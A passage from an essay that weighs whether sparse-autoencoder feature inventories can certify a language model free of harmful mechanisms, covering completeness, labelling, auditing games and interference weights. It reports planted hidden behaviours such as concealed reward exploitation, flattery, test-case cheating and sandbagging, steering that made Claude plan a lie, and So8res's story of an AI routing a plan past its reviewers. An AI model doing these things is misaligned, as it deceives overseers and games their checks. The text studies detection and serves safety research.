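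Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, directly measured how the training data affects a dictionary. They trained dictionaries on five collections of text, using activations from embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Any two of these dictionaries shared between 26% and 59% of their entries. This was much more overlap than a simpler method for finding directions gave, which was mostly none, but a large part of each dictionary still depended on the choice of text.

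Auditors could add conversations, attempted attacks and simulated emergencies to the data. They could also work on one field at a time, as *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) proposes with dictionaries for a single domain. Both would improve coverage of situations the auditors have thought of. But the inventory was also meant to catch problems nobody had thought of, and the auditors don't know what text to add for those.

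### What could count as evidence

Nobody can compare a dictionary with the true list of features, so evidence of completeness has to be indirect. One possible sign is that reconstruction error stops falling as dictionaries are made larger or trained for longer, but the error can level off long before the entries stop changing. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. For Gemma-2-2B, 5 million tokens gave a reconstruction close to that of the largest run, but only 2% of the entries closely matched entries from that run. At 50 million tokens, 29% did.

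Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that autoencoders can reconstruct activations well without learning much about them. They gave each dictionary entry a random direction and let training move it only slightly. These dictionaries explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for normally trained ones. If nearly random directions can do that well, a low reconstruction error is weak evidence that the entries are the model's own features, and even weaker evidence that no feature is missing.

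Auditors could also train several dictionaries independently and compare them. Ecologists use this idea to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release a first catch, then see what share of a second catch has marks. The two Pythia dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose compared had 32,768 entries each and shared 42% of them. The same method would give an estimated total of about 32,768 ÷ 0.42, or 78,000, entries.

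For features, the estimate could be too low or too high. It assumes that every feature is equally easy to find, but dictionaries favour common features, so both will contain the common ones and omit the rare ones, which makes the total too low. If the dictionaries divide the same region of activation space differently, entries that describe the same thing will count as different, which makes the total too high. Two dictionaries built from the same text would also miss the same features, including the one for the code word.

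Even the agreement between dictionaries depends on how researchers train them. Delisle and Tan ranked entries by how much the model's predictions worsen when an entry is removed. In the five most affected models, about 47 of the 50 most important entries had no match in a second dictionary. Most of these entries were different ways of building up a single dominant direction. Removing that direction before training raised the share of the top 50 that matched to between 73% and 99.5%, but the share across whole dictionaries remained between 44% and 68%.

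Peng and colleagues obtained more favourable results. They assumed that activations are sums of a few features from a fixed set, and proved that under suitable conditions a dictionary too small to hold all the features will hold the most common ones, and larger dictionaries will add rarer ones. In line with the theory, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries had a match in every larger size up to 131,072. If this holds for language models in general, an auditor might be able to say that a list includes every feature above a certain frequency. The auditor would still not know the total number of features, which Peng and colleagues describe as unknown and probably very large.

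A more direct test is to generate data from known features and count how many the method finds. Korznikov and colleagues created 3,200 feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions and generated activations with about 20 features present at a time. When all the features were equally common, a top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. Of the three other types of autoencoder they tried, one recovered only 3, although it explained about 67% of the variance.

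They then made some features thousands of times rarer than others, which is closer to real text. All four types of autoencoder now explained about 71% of the variance, but the top-k autoencoder recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. The researchers had given each dictionary exactly as many entries as there were features, an advantage nobody has with a real model.

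Developers could plant features in real models too, as Olah's team did in its auditing game. If a method found all of 300 planted features, an auditor could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of similar features. In a model with a billion features, 1% would be ten million. The planted features would also be ones somebody had thought of, while the auditor is also worried about mechanisms that training produced without anyone's knowledge.

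### Reading the weights instead

Examining the weights can avoid the sampling problem, because a mechanism is in the weights whether or not any text in the sample activates it. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 from each of three features, all between 0 and 1, and a bias of −2.5. It is active only when the three values sum to more than 2.5, so all three features must be strongly present. If each feature occurs on one token in a thousand, independently of the others, the neuron is active on at most one token in a billion, and a sample of a billion tokens may well miss it. But someone who reads the three weights and the bias can see what activates it. All three features are common enough for a dictionary to include, so the rare mechanism is visible as a connection between common features.

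This works if the auditor already knows what the three features are and can separate the real weights from interference. In a large model with superposition, every neuron has small connections to a huge number of features, and there are far too many combinations to inspect.

The weight decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues comes closest to a guarantee because its parts have to add up to the original weights, a check that activation dictionaries lack. But the method still uses text to decide where one part ends and another begins, and when each part is active. A mechanism that none of the text uses would be included in the sum, but the text would give no basis for separating it from its neighbours, so an auditor could miss it even if the decomposition accounted for every weight.

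### Whether small omissions matter

Proponents have a good reply, which is that the list may need to be complete only for mechanisms large enough to matter. When Olah described rare features as dark matter, he added that they are less important because they are uncommon. An auditor who wants to rule out a long-running plan to deceive the developers doesn't need a list that includes rare features such as those for individual coffee shops. Such a plan would presumably have to use the model's representations of its developers, its own situation and what other people believe. A capable model uses these concepts constantly, so they should be among the first that a dictionary finds.

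The reply is plausible for mechanisms that a model needs to use often. But researchers usually judge a feature's importance by how common it is or how much it affects predictions on average, and a dangerous mechanism can score low on both. The code word might never occur in a billion tokens and still cause the model to sabotage a program whenever it does. Deception could also score low in Hubinger's deceptive model, which seldom thinks about it. Delisle and Tan's results give another reason for caution, since a standard ranking by importance picked out entries that mostly failed to appear in a second dictionary.

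Auditors could instead define "large enough" by the effect a mechanism could have on a particular dangerous feature. In the earlier worked example, an incomplete list would suffice if auditors could show that the unlisted inputs never add more than 0.5 to the false-statement feature F.

Whether the reconstruction error can exceed that limit depends on its direction as well as its size. Suppose that F reads a single direction with a total weight of 1, that a typical activation is 10 units from the mean, and that the dictionary leaves 23% of the variance unexplained. The error is then about 4.8 units long. If the layer has 4,000 dimensions and the error is spread evenly over them, it contributes about 0.08 to F, well below the limit. If the whole error lies along the direction F reads, it contributes 4.8, almost ten times the limit. Engels and colleagues' finding that errors are partly predictable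 suggests that they are not spread evenly. The published figures for the error are also averages, so the error could still exceed the limit on some inputs.

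## Whether every entry can be read and judged

Even if researchers could show that their list of features was complete, an auditor would still have to work out what each entry does and decide whether it is harmful. The third premise is that an auditor can do this for every entry. Critics doubt that anyone can call a single feature harmful, and tests show that the labels researchers attach to entries can be poor guides to what the entries do.

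### Whether a feature can be dangerous

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie's main objection to enumerative safety is that the question "is this feature dangerous?" is ill-defined. His example is a gun feature, which could be part of a weapon or of an airport scanner. He compares features to atoms, because a chemist can learn little about how dangerous a molecule is from how dangerous its individual atoms are.

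He also argues that the dangerous properties of a model are high-level abilities, such as hacking or situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances). Situational awareness probably draws on many ordinary features, such as the date, the user's location and what the user needs. No auditor would flag the date as dangerous, and a model without that feature would be a worse assistant.

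Results from Claude 3 Sonnet support him. *Scaling Monosemanticity* examines the moment when Claude begins to refuse a request for instructions to make methamphetamine. The dictionary entry that contributed most to the word "cannot" is active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. An auditor who rejected models for containing such an entry would be rejecting them for a feature that helps them refuse.

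Anthropic researchers had partly answered this objection a year before Segerie raised it, in the 2022 footnote where they said they expected even a harmless model to have features for deception. They ask which circuits a feature feeds. In the gun example, the auditor would check whether the gun feature feeds a circuit that describes pictures or one that aims a gun. This check is well defined if the auditor already knows which circuits are harmful.

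Segerie does not argue separately against the circuit version, but his objection applies to some circuits. A circuit that finds security flaws in software is as useful to an attacker as to a company testing its own systems. But a circuit that makes a model misreport its own work to its developers is harmful whoever the user is. The objection is therefore strong against certificates that rule out misuse, and much weaker against the certificate that proponents mainly want, which concerns deliberate deception.

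### Knowing about lies and lying

*Scaling Monosemanticity* distinguishes between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying. Each needs its own kind of evidence.

An entry that is active on texts about lying is evidence only that the model knows about lies. To test whether an entry can also cause behaviour, the researchers forced it to an unusually high value while the model ran, a method they call feature steering. When they set an entry for secrecy to five times its highest observed value, Claude planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user and keep a secret. When they set an entry for scam emails to ten times its maximum, Claude wrote a scam email it would normally refuse to write.

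These experiments show that activating the entry strongly can produce the behaviour, but perhaps no real prompt ever activates it that strongly. The researchers wrote that a similar experiment with hateful text doesn't mean the model would say such things in normal operation. To establish that a model lies, or that it never will, an auditor has to know what activates the entry in normal use. The researchers therefore thought it more interesting to ask when such features are active than whether they exist.

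The researchers caught Claude in one untruth. They asked it to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, although a model of this kind can't delete anything from the text it has been given. Just before the answer, an entry for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When the researchers raised that entry to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget. They remarked that they might not have predicted that this entry would matter. This is a small example of what proponents hope an inventory will do, since reading the active entries revealed something nobody was looking for. But an auditor who only searched the labels for words like "lying" would have missed it.

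### How researchers make and test labels

Nobody can write millions of labels by hand, so a language model usually guesses them from the texts that activate each entry. In the standard test, which *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes, researchers give the label to another model and see whether it can predict which new texts will activate the entry. Some researchers also run the test in reverse, having a model write new text from the label and checking whether the entry activates.

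A good score on the standard test is weaker evidence than it seems. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) lists earlier findings that support this. In one, labels scored about as well for dictionaries built from an untrained network with random weights as for dictionaries built from a trained one. In another, a label that predicted well when an entry was active didn't necessarily predict what would happen if researchers changed the entry's value.

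A label is specific if the concept is present whenever the entry is active, and sensitive if the entry is active whenever the concept is present. *Scaling Monosemanticity* tested specificity by having Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each of several entries on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). The strongest activations fitted their labels very well and the weak ones less so. Sensitivity was harder to measure because it is hard to collect texts about a concept in an unbiased way. In the paper's one basic check, the Golden Gate Bridge entry was strongly active on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages.

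Auditors who want to show that something is absent need sensitivity most. Suppose an entry labelled "deception" is active in only four-fifths of the cases where the model represents deception. A proof that this entry feeds no harmful circuit wouldn't cover the remaining fifth. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a known pattern of this kind, feature absorption, in which an entry seems to track a concept but is inactive in arbitrary cases, where a different entry is active instead.

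### One label for many entries

An accurate label may also fail to identify a single entry. McCann reanalysed 722 entries from two small models that human experts had carefully labelled. The experts had used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the entries shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 entries. According to the experts' notes, one of these is active in algebra, another in scientific writing and code, and others help to predict words such as "are" and "were". On average, a person who knew the label would still have to choose between about seven entries.

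These figures probably overstate the problem for a whole dictionary, because the collection contains many entries about singular and plural, and some repeats may be the same concept at different layers of a model. But the experts had unlimited time for each entry, and McCann expects automatic labels to be at least as repetitive.

An auditor could miss a harmful entry if its label is true but general enough to fit harmless entries too. For example, fifty entries might all deserve the label "discussions of software testing", although one of them is active only when the model itself is being tested. The standard scoring method wouldn't reveal the difference, because the label does predict when that entry is active. McCann proposes a stricter test in which a judge receives a label and two texts and chooses the text that the label fits better. One text activates only the entry in question, and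 the other activates only a similar entry. A label that fits both entries equally well scores about 50%, the same as guessing. McCann hasn't yet run this test on automatic labels, and estimates that it would cost roughly 32 times as much per entry as the standard method.

### Whether a label predicts an entry's effect

Most labels describe what activates an entry. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats any such description as a hypothesis and separates labels about an entry's input from labels about what the entry contributes to the output. An entry might predict whether a review is positive, or change the tone of the output when researchers increase its activation, without being what the model uses to decide on the tone, so each of these claims needs a different test.

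Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested how well the two kinds of description agree. The researchers chose 29 entries related to social bias or political views from Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary. They steered each entry up and down and ran two bias evaluations, covering 11 types of bias, and two general capability evaluations. Steering between −5 and 5 barely reduced capability, but steering beyond that range made the model worse and sometimes unusable.

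Some features had the effects their labels suggested. Strengthening the feature for anti-abortion views across the moderate range made Claude choose anti-abortion answers 50% more often. Strengthening features for neutrality and for considering several perspectives reduced bias scores in all nine categories of one evaluation.

Others behaved unexpectedly:

- An entry for awareness of gender bias, which is active on discussions of the subject, increased the gender bias score by 10%. It increased the score for age bias by 13%, although it isn't necessarily active in texts about age.
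- The anti-abortion entry increased anti-immigration answers by about 22%. The entry that was actually about immigration increased them by only 4%.

Anthropic concluded that there is no inherent reason for an entry's effect on the output to match the contexts that activate it. The researchers studied 29 entries out of millions and chose them by topic, so the study can't show how often labels mislead. Steering also adds a constant to the activations at every word, including the words of the user's question. This may put the model into states that it never reaches on its own, which may cause some of the side effects. Still, an auditor who approved the gender entry because awareness of bias sounds harmless would have been wrong about its effect under these conditions.

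An auditor who reads circuits can judge an entry better, because the weights out of it show how it affects later parts of the model. But those later parts are entries too, and the auditor understands them through their labels.

### Searching for a planted behaviour

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game like the one Olah's team had played with an image classifier. They gave a language model the objective of exploiting flaws in how its training awarded scores, then trained it further to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three found it.

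One technique introduced in the game relies only on the model's behaviour. The auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things the model has learned to hide when it speaks as an assistant. Auditors in the game also had the model continue plain text with no chat format.

People can play such a game only once, because they then know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a version that AI agents can repeat. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They made four versions of each, which gave 56 models, and trained all of them not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent ended each run with ten guesses, and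 the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tools | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Chat and plain-text continuation, with a second AI model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |

Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall, though they helped in some cases. The clearest was a model that argued against laws regulating AI. With ordinary chat, the agent discovered this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it noticed entries about AI governance and criticism of government, asked about them, and succeeded in 8 of 16. Several other tools did better on the same model, with 14 or 15 successes.

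Another model cheated on programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. The sparse autoencoder brought up an accurately labelled entry about the input and output formats of programming contests, which was directly relevant to the cheating. The auditing agent saw the entry but didn't understand what it meant, and went on asking general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger agent might do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve.

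The tool showed only entries that were active on 50 general prompts, after another model had discarded those that looked like noise. The test therefore can't show how well an auditor who had read the whole inventory would do.

### Why finding one fault doesn't show that there are none

Every model the agent investigated in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, and the agent knew there was something to find. A real auditor has to decide when to stop looking without knowing whether there is anything to find.

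Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden harmful behaviour, and that an audit finds it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have the behaviour and the audit misses 42 of them. The other 900 also pass, so 42 of the 942 models with clean audits, or about 4.5%, have the behaviour. The audit cuts the risk by a little more than half, which is useful but not enough to support a universal claim of safety.

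The real figure could be worse or better. The hidden behaviours came from narrow fine-tuning, which tends to change a small, readable part of a model, so a fault that develops throughout training might be harder to find. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the models. On the most difficult group, the average success rate was 22%, and nine of the twelve added tools did worse than ordinary chat alone. In another game, auditors had to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that access to the models' behaviour alone was not enough.

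Enumerative safety is supposed to leave nothing unexplored, because the auditor reads every entry. But an auditor who misunderstands some entries is in much the same position as one whose search sometimes misses things, and needs to know how often the misunderstandings occur.

### How long the reading would take

At one minute an entry, a person would need about 567,000 hours to read the 34 million entries in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary, or 283 years at 2,000 working hours a year. The table gives the same calculation for other amounts of reading.

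| What the auditors read | Items | Working years at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| Entries that are in use in the largest dictionary | 12 million | 100 |
| All entries in that dictionary | 34 million | 283 |
| All features, by Olah's rough estimate | 1 billion | 8,300 |
| A hundred connections for each entry in use | 1.2 billion | 10,000 |

A company could do the 283 years of work in one year by hiring 283 people, and it could skip the entries that are never active. The team that built the dictionary wrote that it has too many features to inspect exhaustively, but that team was small. The problems in the other rows are more serious, because the subtler kind of certificate depends on connections as well as entries. The dictionary also covers only one layer of one model, and the company would have to repeat some of the work after every change to the weights.

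A minute is also not long to judge an entry. To find out what a single entry for errors in code does, the Anthropic researchers tested it on bugs in Python, C and Scheme, on division by zero and on invalid inputs, and checked that it ignored spelling mistakes in English prose. Steering it upwards made Claude invent an error message for correct code, and steering it downwards made Claude ignore a real bug. Even after these tests, the researchers suspected that many other features represent errors in code. Kim and colleagues note that researchers who inspect entries by hand typically look at about a hundred.

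Mistakes also add up. If readers wrongly flagged one harmless entry in a thousand, the entries in use would produce 12,000 false alarms. Investigating them at an hour each would take six more working years, which is manageable. Overlooking a dangerous entry is worse because nobody would check it again.

### Reading families instead of entries

Olah's main reason for hoping that features are organised is that some form families. In image models, the curve detectors in a family differ only in the angle of the curve they detect, and the weights between them follow the same pattern. An auditor who understands one curve detector and the role of the angle therefore understands them all. Olah thought that language models might have families for emotions or famous people.

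He also found some evidence that networks sort their features by topic. In image models built with separate branches, similar neurons gathered in the same branch, and the weights of models without branches seemed to have a similar arrangement. He expected superposition to hide this arrangement until researchers had separated the features. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a later study of Claude 3 Sonnet, gives this some support. The entries whose directions are closest to that of the Golden Gate Bridge entry include other places in San Francisco, and entries near each other generally have related meanings.

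The work could also shrink if the same features and circuits recur in different models, because understanding one model would then help with the next. Olah calls this universality and thought it was likely to be true to some extent.

Grouping entries into families would greatly shorten the reading, but the auditor would have to assume that unread members fit the family's pattern. A family might have one entry for each of 5,000 words in each of 50 languages, or 250,000 entries. If the auditor reads the pattern and checks 100 members at random, and a single member also does something else, such as switching off a safety check, the sample has only a 0.04% chance of including it. A better check would be to have a computer compare the weights of all 250,000 members with the pattern and list the exceptions, which doesn't require understanding each entry. But small irregularities are common in networks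 with superposition, and the computer would need a rule for deciding which of them matter.

Families also help least where entries have little in common. Kim and colleagues give an example in which two entries divide mathematical terms between them for no discernible reason. An auditor could not summarise this division, so they would have to look at both entries and treat them as one.

### Reading by AI

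The other way to cope with the number of features is to have AI systems read them. Olah thought there was a significant chance that this would be very important, because interpretability might keep up with AI only if it improves as AI does. He would still have preferred an analysis that people can follow. He compared an analysis they can't follow to the computer proof of the four-colour theorem (that four colours are enough for any map), which no person can follow in full.

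His more serious worry, that auditors would have to trust the AI that helps them, already applies to how researchers label features. Kim and colleagues point out that one language model writes the labels, another grades them, and people see very little of either. They cite a finding that language models can coordinate to produce deceptive labels.

How much auditors must trust a label depends on what it claims. If a model labels an entry as active on texts about bridges, auditors can collect such texts and check. This test would catch a false label but not one that is true and uninformative. If a model labelled the entry that detects tests "discussions of software testing" to hide it, the label could still get a good score, for the reason McCann gives. Auditors would have a better chance of noticing if they used McCann's stricter comparison between neighbouring entries. No test of this sort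 checks the last step, when the model decides whether an entry is harmful.

The problem is sharper when the reader resembles the model being audited. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a recent method that uses two adapted copies of the model. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must contain enough information to identify it, but as the title indicates, it may still not explain it.

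Using several readers helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose a harmful mechanism involves five entries, and each reading has a 10% chance of missing the problem in an entry. The chance of missing all five is one in 100,000 if the misses are independent, but could be as high as 10% if one AI reads all five and a single blind spot causes the misses. An auditing model from the same developer, trained on similar data in a similar way, may well share a flaw with the model it audits.

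Kim and colleagues try to keep people involved without making them read every entry. In their system, three models from different companies label 16,384 entries of Google's Gemma 2 9B, and agreement among the models is treated as a sign of reliability. Because the models may agree only through a shared bias, the system also compares three scores for each label. A person then judges a small selection of entries, and a simple program learns from these judgements to sort the rest. The program directs the person to cases where it is uncertain, and later to cases where it is confident but two other programs disagree.

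This resembles the compromise Olah suggested, in which AI speeds up the work and people verify the important parts. It is a sensible way to find bad labels in a dictionary, but a safety certificate based on it requires someone to know which parts are important. Auditors looking for a particular mechanism, such as a connection between a deception feature and the model's reports to its developers, can have people check every entry near it. When nobody has thought of the problem, the AI chooses which entries people see, and they may never see a harmful one it has sorted with the harmless ones.

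## Whether the parts settle what the whole will do

Suppose an auditor has a complete list and can read every entry. The fourth premise is that facts about these parts settle what the whole model does. This is trivially true in one sense, because a network's weights and input determine the probability of every output. But the auditor also has to be able to work out from the parts, without trying every input, that a harmful behaviour never occurs.

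### Danger in the assembly

Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* compares features to atoms. Silver cyanate and silver fulminate illustrate the comparison. Both contain equal numbers of silver, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen atoms, but only the fulminate explodes at a light touch. A list of atoms is the same for both compounds, but a chemist who also knows which atoms are bonded to which can distinguish them. Similarly, an inventory that includes the connections between features can distinguish two models with identical features.

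*Deep Deceptiveness* (So8res, 2023), a post by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, presents a harder case in a story about an AI that sends lists of experiments to a biology laboratory, where staff review long lists before starting work. Developers have trained the AI to stop any thought that resembles deception. The AI notices that long, unfamiliar lists cause delays, but it can't consider why, because thinking about the reviewers is a step towards deception.

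When its reasoning keeps stalling, the AI uses a technique that has worked on other problems. It translates the situation into an abstract network of points and links, as it does for strategy games, and searches there for a solution. The solution it finds is to send about a dozen small requests first and then the long list on a particular weekday. This plan gets past its reviewers, and the AI found it without any thought that the training would have caught.

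So8res calls the story fanciful and does not claim that real systems will reason this way. The general argument is that when deception would serve an AI's goals, that is a fact about the world, and an AI good at exploiting useful facts will tend to find it. Developers can train away openly deceptive thoughts without much loss of ability, but training an AI not to look at problems from a new angle would cripple it.

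The post is about training, but its story is also a problem for auditors. They would approve an inventory entry for translating problems into abstract form, and they could truthfully certify that no deception feature feeds the AI's planning. Information about the reviewers still reaches the plan, through a connection the auditors could find. But that connection also carries the positions in a strategy game, so a certificate forbidding it would rule out useful reasoning too.

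So8res sees two possible solutions. One is to build an AI whose goals deception really wouldn't serve. The other is to understand the AI's patterns of thought, and how it recombines them, well enough to notice when a combination is heading towards deception. A complete inventory of circuits is meant to provide the understanding that the second solution requires, so its usefulness depends largely on whether anyone could check the connections.

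### How many connections there are

The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million entries, which form about 580 trillion pairs. Reading the pairs at one minute each would take about 4.8 billion working years. The entries all come from one layer, so they don't feed into each other. A map of circuits would need entries from many layers. A later Anthropic dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features across all layers, which form about 450 trillion pairs.

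Calculating the weights is easy compared with reading them. If each one takes 8,000 arithmetic operations, a chip that performs 100 trillion operations a second could calculate 580 trillion weights in about 13 hours. Most pairs presumably have no meaningful connection, and if a computer could discard those, the number left to read might be manageable. The amount of reading therefore depends on whether anyone can tell a meaningful weight from a meaningless one.

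A neuron may also need three features at once before it becomes active, and 34 million entries form about 6.6 × 10²¹ groups of three. A certificate has to hold for all of these groups, even though nobody would check them one at a time.

### Interference weights

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, explain why meaningless weights are so common. When the features in two layers are in superposition, the weights between them are too. A virtual weight is the calculated connection between two features. Interference weights are virtual weights that exist only because the features share dimensions.

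The pentagon network from the 2022 paper shows how they arise. Its task is to copy five features, so it needs only five connections, one from each feature to itself. But the five arrows overlap, and if each has length 1, the 25 virtual weights are:

- 5 weights of 1, which do the copying
- 10 weights of 0.31, between neighbouring arrows
- 10 weights of −0.81, between arrows further apart

The last 20 are interference. The network would do better without them, but it can't remove them while it has only two dimensions.

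Olah and colleagues trained a larger network of the same kind, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. It has 10,000 virtual weights, of which it needs only 100. To find out which weights were real, they measured how much the network's error changed when they removed each one. They also trained a second network from a different random start. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

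That was an easy case, because the real weights were also the large ones. In a second experiment, the network had to learn a more complicated set of connections, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, and the real weights and the noise overlapped in size. Dropping the small weights would have removed some of the circuit and kept some of the noise. The researchers had seen the same overlap in a real one-layer language model. They ask readers to treat the note like a colleague's early results at a lab meeting.

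The accurate ways of separating the two kinds take a lot of computation, which grows with the square of the number of features. Olah and colleagues were training dictionaries with tens of millions of features and worried they would eventually need billions, and a billion features form about 500 quadrillion pairs.

Interference matters much less when researchers study one prompt, because only a few hundred features may be active on a word and a weight from an inactive feature contributes nothing. A description of the model on all prompts has to include every weight, even large ones between features that have never been active together. The researchers think interference may be the fundamental obstacle to describing a whole model this way.

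They also think auditors can quite likely ignore interference weights when asking what a model has learned to do, though they aren't fully convinced. But interference weights do affect the output, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. A certificate that ignored these weights would therefore be narrower than the one enumerative safety was meant to provide. The auditor could say that the model has learned no mechanism for deceiving people, but couldn't rule out an input that would make it deceive them.

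### Explaining one prompt at a time

Anthropic's main response was to study single prompts with a method called attribution graphs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers build a replacement model in which features replace the neurons. Wherever it differs from the original on a given prompt, they add an "error node" that makes up the difference but has no interpretation. They then trace which features contributed to the output, remove the minor ones and group the rest by meaning. To test the graph, they suppress or boost some of the features in the original model and check whether the output changes as predicted.

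Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, Claude answered "Sacramento". So the intermediate step in the graph was real, although a more direct association between Dallas and Austin operated alongside it.

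The graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Lindsey and colleagues write that even in those cases their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and they chose the published examples because the method worked on them. They describe these examples as existence proofs, which are of limited use to an auditor who has to show that a model lacks a particular mechanism.

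A study of how Claude writes poetry shows why failing to find a feature is hard to interpret. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyming words such as "rabbit" were active before it began the second line, and changing them changed how the line ended. The researchers found such planning features in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, Claude may not have planned ahead, or the dictionary may have lacked the features for the planned words. An auditor who searched for a hidden plan and found nothing would face the same ambiguity.

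Earlier circuit studies were even narrower. Segerie pointed out in 2023 that a well-known study of GPT-2 explains why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John" in certain sentences, but not why those two names are the candidates.

### From one prompt to every prompt

Researchers could try to build a general account by combining the circuits they find on many prompts. That works if the model uses the same circuit each time. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual procedure assumes this. The procedure scores each connection on every example of a task, averages the scores and returns one circuit, so it can't reveal when a model handles half of the examples one way and half another.

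Whether circuits recur across inputs depends on the size of their components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components mostly reuse the same components across inputs, with median reuse of 89% under one method of finding circuits and 78% under another. For single neurons, the median was about 4% under both methods. The large components are too coarse for an auditor, because one of them may do many jobs.

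The same paper found that the two methods often disagreed about which parts made up a circuit. For the same task, only 23% of the components that either method chose appeared in both circuits. Circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. The choice of method therefore affected the result more than the choice of task did, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify that a circuit is absent.

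Feature-level results are a little more encouraging. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced how a model builds its representation of a concept on 100 prompts. The circuits differed from prompt to prompt, but the features that best predicted the concept turned up 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. If that holds generally, an auditor might be able to describe the common core of a mechanism, but a universal claim would have to cover the parts that vary too.

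The alternative is to start from the virtual weights and filter out the interference. One method multiplies each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together. *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that the adjusted weights can differ greatly from the originals and depend on the texts the researchers used. The method therefore brings back some of the sampling problem that reading weights was meant to avoid.

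Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, tested filtering on a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters that they had trained on ordinary text and code. Writing out all the connections between its tokens, positions, features and outputs produced about 331 million virtual weights.

Researchers found clear cases of interference. When the model is partway through the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" and has just read "IN", the largest direct weight from "IN" favours the ending "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set, so this weight only makes predictions worse. Other parts of the model outweigh it, and the correct ending, "E", still gets a reasonable score.

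To find such weights automatically, the researchers measured how much each one affects the model's output on average, which they call its effectiveness. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07, but the remaining 15% of the 331 million weights is still about 50 million, or 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping only 1% made the model much worse.

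They also estimated how many weights help the model, by measuring how the loss changes without them. Nearly half of a random sample helped on average, though many of these effects were tiny.

| Share of the total benefit to keep | Share of weights needed | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% | about 8 million |
| 99% | 13.6% | about 45 million |

The first row may be enough for a general understanding of the model. An auditor should worry more about the rest, because a weight that responds only to a secret code word would be among the first the filter removed.

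Turner and colleagues suspect that better scoring won't make this model much simpler. They think researchers need different units, such as languages or parts of speech instead of individual tokens, and that the right units would make most of the weights unnecessary. Nobody has yet found such units, even for a model with one layer.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Another way to deal with an incomplete explanation is to prove how much harm the unexplained part could do. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for 151 very small models. Each reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. The models have one layer with one attention head and no neurons, and are right 99.92% of the time on average.

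The researchers took one of these models apart and checked that the others work the same way. The attention head gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight for each step up in value, and copies the number with the most weight. A number five higher than the rest therefore gets nearly 500 times as much attention as each of the others.

They then used this explanation to prove that the models' accuracy can't fall below a certain level. A proof can use whatever the explanation covers but must assume worst-case behaviour from everything else. The more of the model the explanation covers, the fewer cases a computer has to check.

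| Strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Treat the model's separate paths separately, and check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the explanation of how attention and copying work | 70.2% | 2 million |

This result is encouraging for the fourth premise, because facts about the parts yielded a guarantee about the whole model with far less work than testing every input. The proofs were also better where the explanation was more accurate, so *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations. It names two later papers that use the method.

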